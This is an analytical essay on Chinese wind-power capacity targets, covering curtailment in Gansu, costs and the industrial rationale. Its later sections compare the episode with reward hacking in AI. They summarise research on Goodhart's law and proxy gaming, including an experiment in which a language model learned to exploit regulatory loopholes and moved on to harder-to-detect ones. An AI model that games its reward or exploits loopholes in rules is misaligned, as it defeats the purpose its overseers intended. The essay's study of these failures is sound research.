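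This is good evidence that paying for capacity lowers output, but it supports only part of the Chinese claim. The sites and turbines were already fixed, so the main test can't show whether capacity rewards lead to worse ones. The effect is also small compared with the Chinese shortfall. Undoing a 10–12% loss would raise China's 2013 capacity factor by two to three percentage points, while the gap to technical potential was about 30. Even that estimate is probably too high, since Chinese farms already earned money for each kilowatt-hour and could not get onto a full grid by accepting a lower price.

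Paying for output can even do harm on a crowded grid. Aldy and colleagues cite work by Petersen and colleagues (2021) on Spain, which replaced output subsidies for existing wind farms with payments for capacity. The change lowered the cost of running the power system because wind farms no longer had a reason to supply unneeded electricity on very windy days. Gansu in 2016 was more like Spain on those days than like the United States in 2009.

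### Capacity as an industrial target

Capacity also looks like a more sensible target if the main aim was to build a turbine industry. IISD's *As Wind Power Expands in China* says that capacity targets helped the industry grow, but that generation targets would have encouraged companies to connect their turbines and grid operators to take the power.

This defence has some merit. Manufacturers needed large, predictable orders, and a capacity target provided them without delaying orders until the grid was ready. According to Lam and colleagues, the investment cost of a Chinese wind farm fell from 8.9 million yuan per megawatt in 2004 to 6.6 million in 2012, compared with about 10.7 million for an American wind farm in 2012. Cheap turbines have lasting value that one year's generation figures don't measure.

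However, a generation target would also have created demand for turbines, with more pressure to make them work. Early orders went to domestic firms mainly because of rules favouring Chinese-made parts, which were in force until 2009. Fast growth also hurt quality. Lu and colleagues describe collapsed towers, broken blades and fires from the second half of 2009 onwards, as the early turbines aged. The defence of rewarding capacity is most convincing for the first few years, when China had hardly any turbine industry. By 2012 domestic firms supplied over 92% of new capacity, so there was much less reason to put up turbines faster than the grid could use them.

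### What the shortfall cost

Lam and colleagues estimated how much the missing electricity added to the cost of wind power. A wind farm costs nearly the same whether it produces a lot or a little, so lower output means a higher cost per kilowatt-hour. They compared the output that developers had forecast in their applications for carbon credits with the actual output of the national fleet. At the forecast output, wind power would have cost 0.49 yuan per kilowatt-hour in 2006 and 0.39 in 2012, but at the actual output it cost 1.02 and 0.59.

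These figures overstate the damage, especially for 2006, because they divide each year's output by the capacity installed at the end of the year. They also treat one year's output as typical of a farm's whole life, although a turbine that spends its first months unconnected may run normally for the next 19 years. Huenteler and colleagues' correction for start dates lowers the 2006 cost to about 0.63 yuan, and applying their 2013 correction to 2012 gives about 0.51. With these corrections, wind power cost roughly 30% more than developers had forecast in both years, rather than 100% more in 2006 and 50% more in 2012.

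Lam and colleagues also report an even smaller shortfall, with Chinese wind projects earning about 87% of the carbon credits that their developers had forecast between 2004 and 2012. Credits depend on verified output, so this figure probably misses some of the time turbines spent waiting for a connection.

The effect on the cost of cutting carbon was much larger, because that cost depends on the difference in cost between wind and coal power. Suppose coal power costs 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Wind power at 0.39 yuan costs 0.04 more, and at 0.59 it costs 0.24 more, so each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided costs six times as much. Lam and colleagues' estimate for 2012 is 207 yuan per tonne, compared with an expected 33. With wind at the corrected 0.51 yuan, each tonne avoided in this example would cost four times as much as expected.

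## How closely does the episode resemble proxy gaming by AI systems?

Writers on AI do not seem to have discussed the Chinese wind case. They usually explain Goodhart's law with older stories, some of doubtful truth. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, the wiki entry *Goodhart's Law* describes a Soviet factory that made tiny shoes because officials judged it by the number of shoes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses school tests and a nail factory as examples, but calls the nail story apocryphal. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes rat catchers in colonial Hanoi who cut off rats' tails for a bounty and let the rats go to breed.

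The usual example from AI is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a trained agent went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites this case among others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) mentions windmills, but only to point out that a large group of them can slow the wind. The comparison with China is therefore a possible one, but not an established example. One advantage of the Chinese case over the Soviet shoes is that China published figures for both the proxy and the goal.

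In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-reward actions more likely. The reward is a proxy for what the designers want. In the wind case, capacity corresponds to the reward and useful electricity to the goal. Power companies and local officials optimised for capacity, but companies also earned money for each kilowatt-hour, so the reward partly reflected the goal.

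China passed its national wind targets too early for them to have driven construction, but provincial targets could be more demanding. Gansu's 2011 plan called for 17 GW of wind capacity by the end of 2015, according to Climatescope (2015), a survey of clean-energy markets. The province still needed another 4.5 GW to meet the target at that date, even though its grid was already rejecting much of the power from existing turbines.

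### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can stop serving the goal. In the simplest, called *regressional*, the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so the highest scores tend to include large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are rarely as good as their height suggests.

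Chinese provinces show something similar. In 2016 Gansu ranked third in connected wind capacity but sixth in wind electricity delivered. Yunnan delivered more (14.8 TWh against 13.6) with little more than half the turbines. A planner who knew this could expect less from the provinces with the most capacity. But random error explains little of Gansu's shortfall, because the shortfall had definite causes and grew as the province built more turbines.

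The *extremal* mechanism applies when a proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. While wind farms were scarce, a grid could absorb most of what a new farm produced. In 2013 Gansu's grid absorbed about four fifths of the province's potential wind output. By 2016 annual potential output had risen by 9 TWh, but annual delivered output had risen by only 1.7 TWh, less than a fifth as much.

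This looks like a threshold in capacity relative to what the grid and its customers could use. It can't have been a fixed amount of capacity, because Inner Mongolia had twice Gansu's capacity and half its curtailment rate. Low capacity also didn't guarantee that turbines would be used, since around 18% of them lacked a grid connection in 2006, when China had very little wind power.

A *causal* failure occurs when someone pushes up the proxy, but its link to the goal depended on something else. Capacity is a good guide to electricity when planners build turbines and power lines together, but rewarding turbines alone breaks that connection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar AI example with a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to score long answers higher,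 and the language model then produces longer answers that are no better.

This mechanism fits both the unconnected turbines of 2010 and Gansu's full grid. The strongest evidence is from 2017, when Gansu connected only 50 MW of new turbines but delivered 38% more wind power. The long-distance line to Hunan opened that year. Better wind probably helped too, since potential output rose by 17%, but Gansu had been curtailing 43% of its wind power and would have curtailed much of the increase if nothing else had changed. The mechanism doesn't cover badly sited or inefficient turbines, which lose output before it reaches the grid.

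In the *adversarial* mechanism, someone with other goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The wind equivalent would be a company that built turbines only to fill its quota and never expected to run them. Interviews by Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that most companies expected curtailment to end.

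Developers deliberately gamed numbers, but mainly numbers other than the capacity target. They kept farms at 49.5 MW to avoid central approval, and some understated future curtailment to reach the required return. Developers also rushed to beat the tariff cut at the end of 2015. According to China Energy Portal's *2015 wind power installations and production by province*, China connected 33 GW of wind that year, compared with about 20 GW each in 2014 and 2016.

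People can also game a number without intending to. The China Project's *The Quantified Country*, an essay on targets in Chinese government, argues that officials acting in good faith work on whatever a metric captures and lose sight of the rest. That seems to describe local governments chasing investment better than the cobra story does. It is also closer to reinforcement learning, where an agent can exploit a reward without intending to cheat.

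### Did electricity fall as capacity rose?

Skalse and colleagues define a proxy and a goal as "hackable" if switching from one policy (a way of choosing actions) to another could raise the proxy and lower the goal. If *J* is the total reward a policy earns on average, there must be two policies π and π′ such that

*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>goal</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>goal</sub>(π′).

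Capacity and electricity easily meet this condition. Suppose a company can spend the same money on either 80 MW of turbines with a capacity factor of 25% or 100 MW with a capacity factor of 15%. The 100 MW farm would generate less electricity, 131 GWh a year compared with 175 GWh.

However, Skalse and colleagues also prove that almost every proxy is hackable if the agent may use any policy, including ones that act partly at random. The only exceptions are proxies that rank policies exactly as the goal does and cases where one of the two rewards is constant. Calling capacity hackable therefore tells us little about capacity in particular, and does not mean that companies chose the worse option.

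In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) count a case as "Goodharting" only if the true reward first rises as an agent optimises the proxy harder, and then drops. They measure the drop from the peak on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. They found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated worlds such as a grid of squares that an agent has to cross.

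China's national record looks more like the four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments in which optimising the proxy harder did not lower the true reward. Wind generation rose every year, from 134.9 TWh in 2013 to 305.7 TWh in 2017. Between 2013 and 2016, connected capacity grew by 93% and generation by 79%, so the link between them weakened but did not reverse. The comparison is loose because Karwowski and colleagues changed how hard the agent optimised while keeping its environment the same, whereas China's electricity demand and grid were also growing. Generation could therefore have risen even if the last turbines built each year added nothing.

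Gansu came closer to a reversal. The figures below are official statistics from China Energy Portal, from *2013 wind power installations and production by province* to *2017 wind power installations and production by province*. Potential output is delivered plus curtailed electricity.

| Year | Connected capacity (GW) | Potential output (TWh) | Delivered output (TWh) | Curtailment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
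| 2013 | 7.0 | 15.0 | 11.9 | 21% |
| 2014 | 10.1 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 11% |
| 2015 | 12.5 | 20.9 | 12.7 | 39% |
| 2016 | 12.8 | 24.0 | 13.6 | 43% |
| 2017 | 12.8 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 33% |

Delivered output fell 6% in 2014, while capacity rose 43%. But extra turbines crowding the grid can't explain the drop, because curtailed electricity also fell, from 3.1 TWh to about 1.4 TWh. Even Climatescope's higher curtailment rate of 15% would imply only 2.0 TWh of curtailment.

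Weak wind is a better explanation for the fall. China Energy Portal's *2014 wind power installations and production by province* reports that average wind speeds across China were 8–12% lower than in earlier years. Most of Gansu's new turbines also seem to have started too late to contribute much. Its farms generated 11.2 TWh at an average of 1,596 full-load hours, which implies about 7.0 GW of capacity, the amount already connected at the end of 2013. A change in the statistics may explain a small part of the fall, since the 2014 table counts only electricity sent to the grid.

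In 2015 and 2016, Gansu's extra capacity added little electricity, but output did not fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If the goal was electricity alone, Gansu's case was near the weak form.

The answer can change if the goal includes cost. Gansu connected 5.7 GW between the end of 2013 and the end of 2016, which would have cost about 38 billion yuan at the 2012 average of 6.6 million yuan per megawatt. The extra 1.7 TWh a year was worth about 0.85 billion yuan at 0.50 yuan per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the investment would have taken about 45 years to pay back, before interest and repairs, while a turbine lasts perhaps 20 years.

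Based on the 2016 figures, Gansu would have been better off without most of these turbines. But in 2017 output was 6.9 TWh above its 2013 level, which shortens the payback to 11 years. That calculation overstates the new turbines' contribution, because the older ones also benefited from the new line. Whether the expansion did harm therefore depends on how long the later improvement lasted and on what counts as the goal.

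A policy can also fall short of its goal without output ever dropping. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model of workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In the adapted model, an AI agent divides limited effort among several kinds of quality. The agent gives each quality that the reward measures a weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *w* is the quality's true value, *r* is the value the reward assigns to it, and λ (between 0 and 1) is how strongly the reward influences the agent. It gives an unmeasured quality a weight of only (1 − λ)*w*.

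Suppose a power company's behaviour follows its capacity quota with λ = 0.4. It would value good siting at 60% of its true worth, and would put too little effort into it compared with adding megawatts. Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the agent always does worse than it would with the ideal division of effort. Output can still grow every year, particularly when cheap finance keeps enlarging the budget. The gap between Chinese wind farms' output and their technical potential fits this pattern, though the evidence that capacity rewards caused it is incomplete.

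### An AI system that found loopholes in regulations

An experiment by Liu, Mou and colleagues resembles the wind episode more closely than CoastRunners does, because it involved public rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes 72 simulated settings, each with written regulations, a role for the AI and a score to maximise. The researchers based 32 settings on real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed, and removed the fixes. One of these regulations was a US rule on share trading by company insiders. The other 40 settings had planted loopholes, and half of these were versions of the same settings moved to fictional worlds.

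The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote plans in ordinary prose, and a second model, Gemini-3-flash, translated them into actions and calculated the outcome. A plan received no reward if it broke any rule added since training began. Valid plans received more reward if they scored well compared with the model's other attempts, and a bonus if they beat the previous best. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but each time it exploited one, the system added a rule to close it and training continued.

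In the historical settings, the trained model found 61.25% of the known loopholes, and 90.85% of the strategies it produced matched one of them. With the same number of attempts but no further training, the original model found 53.75%, and 84.34% of its strategies matched. Training therefore made the model better at finding loopholes, but it could already find most of them without it. The model may also have read about some of them, since they were publicly documented. Gemini-3-flash judged the matches and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 checked pairs.

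The 49.5 MW wind farm is the part of the Chinese episode most like proxy gaming by AI systems, because it complied with the approval rule while defeating its purpose. A turbine idled by a full grid is less similar, because its owner has found no loophole and loses money whenever the grid operator refuses its power. Liu and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show a reversal in Karwowski and colleagues' sense, because they identified hacking by comparing strategies with known loopholes and didn't track how well the model served each regulation's purpose during training.

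### Where the comparison breaks down

In that experiment, one model chose the plan and received the reward for it, whereas in China developers, grid companies and provincial officials shared the responsibility. Much of China's waste was a failure of coordination, which has no real counterpart in a single trained system. A developer that cared only about useful electricity might have chosen better sites, but grid companies in Gansu would still have refused much of its output. A capable CoastRunners agent whose only goal was to finish the race, by contrast, could have done so.

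A reinforcement learning run can also try thousands of strategies against the same reward and reinforce the ones that score best, whereas a power company builds each wind farm once and keeps it for 20 years. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, think proxy gaming becomes more dangerous as the optimiser becomes more capable. They note that most known reward hacking has been benign and that designers can usually fix the objective, but they expect catastrophe when a very capable agent pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes.

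One hypothetical case is an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. An agent acting at random would do little damage, because it would struggle to produce a change that the operators accepted, but a highly capable one could do far more. The Chinese companies were nowhere near that capable, and their surplus turbines mostly wasted money and left coal plants burning fuel that wind could have saved. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what a very powerful optimiser would do.

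China's problem was also relatively easy to see because the government published capacity, generation and curtailment by province, so outsiders could compare the proxy with the goal. AI developers often use a proxy because they can't measure the goal well, and a high score may then hide the failure. But Wang and Huang point out that, before releasing a system, developers can often calculate from a reward model which qualities it overvalues or undervalues. Chinese officials had no comparable way to find out how much weight a company's managers gave to the quota.

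The government also had years to respond. According to the Wilson Center, a US research institute, the share of unconnected turbines had roughly halved to 15% by 2013. Curtailment did not begin its long decline until 2017.

AI developers can often change a reward and retrain a model much faster than a government can build a power line, and their mistakes don't leave badly placed turbines behind. But these faster fixes may not last. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, closing one loophole pushed the model towards others that were harder to detect, and the process did not stabilise.
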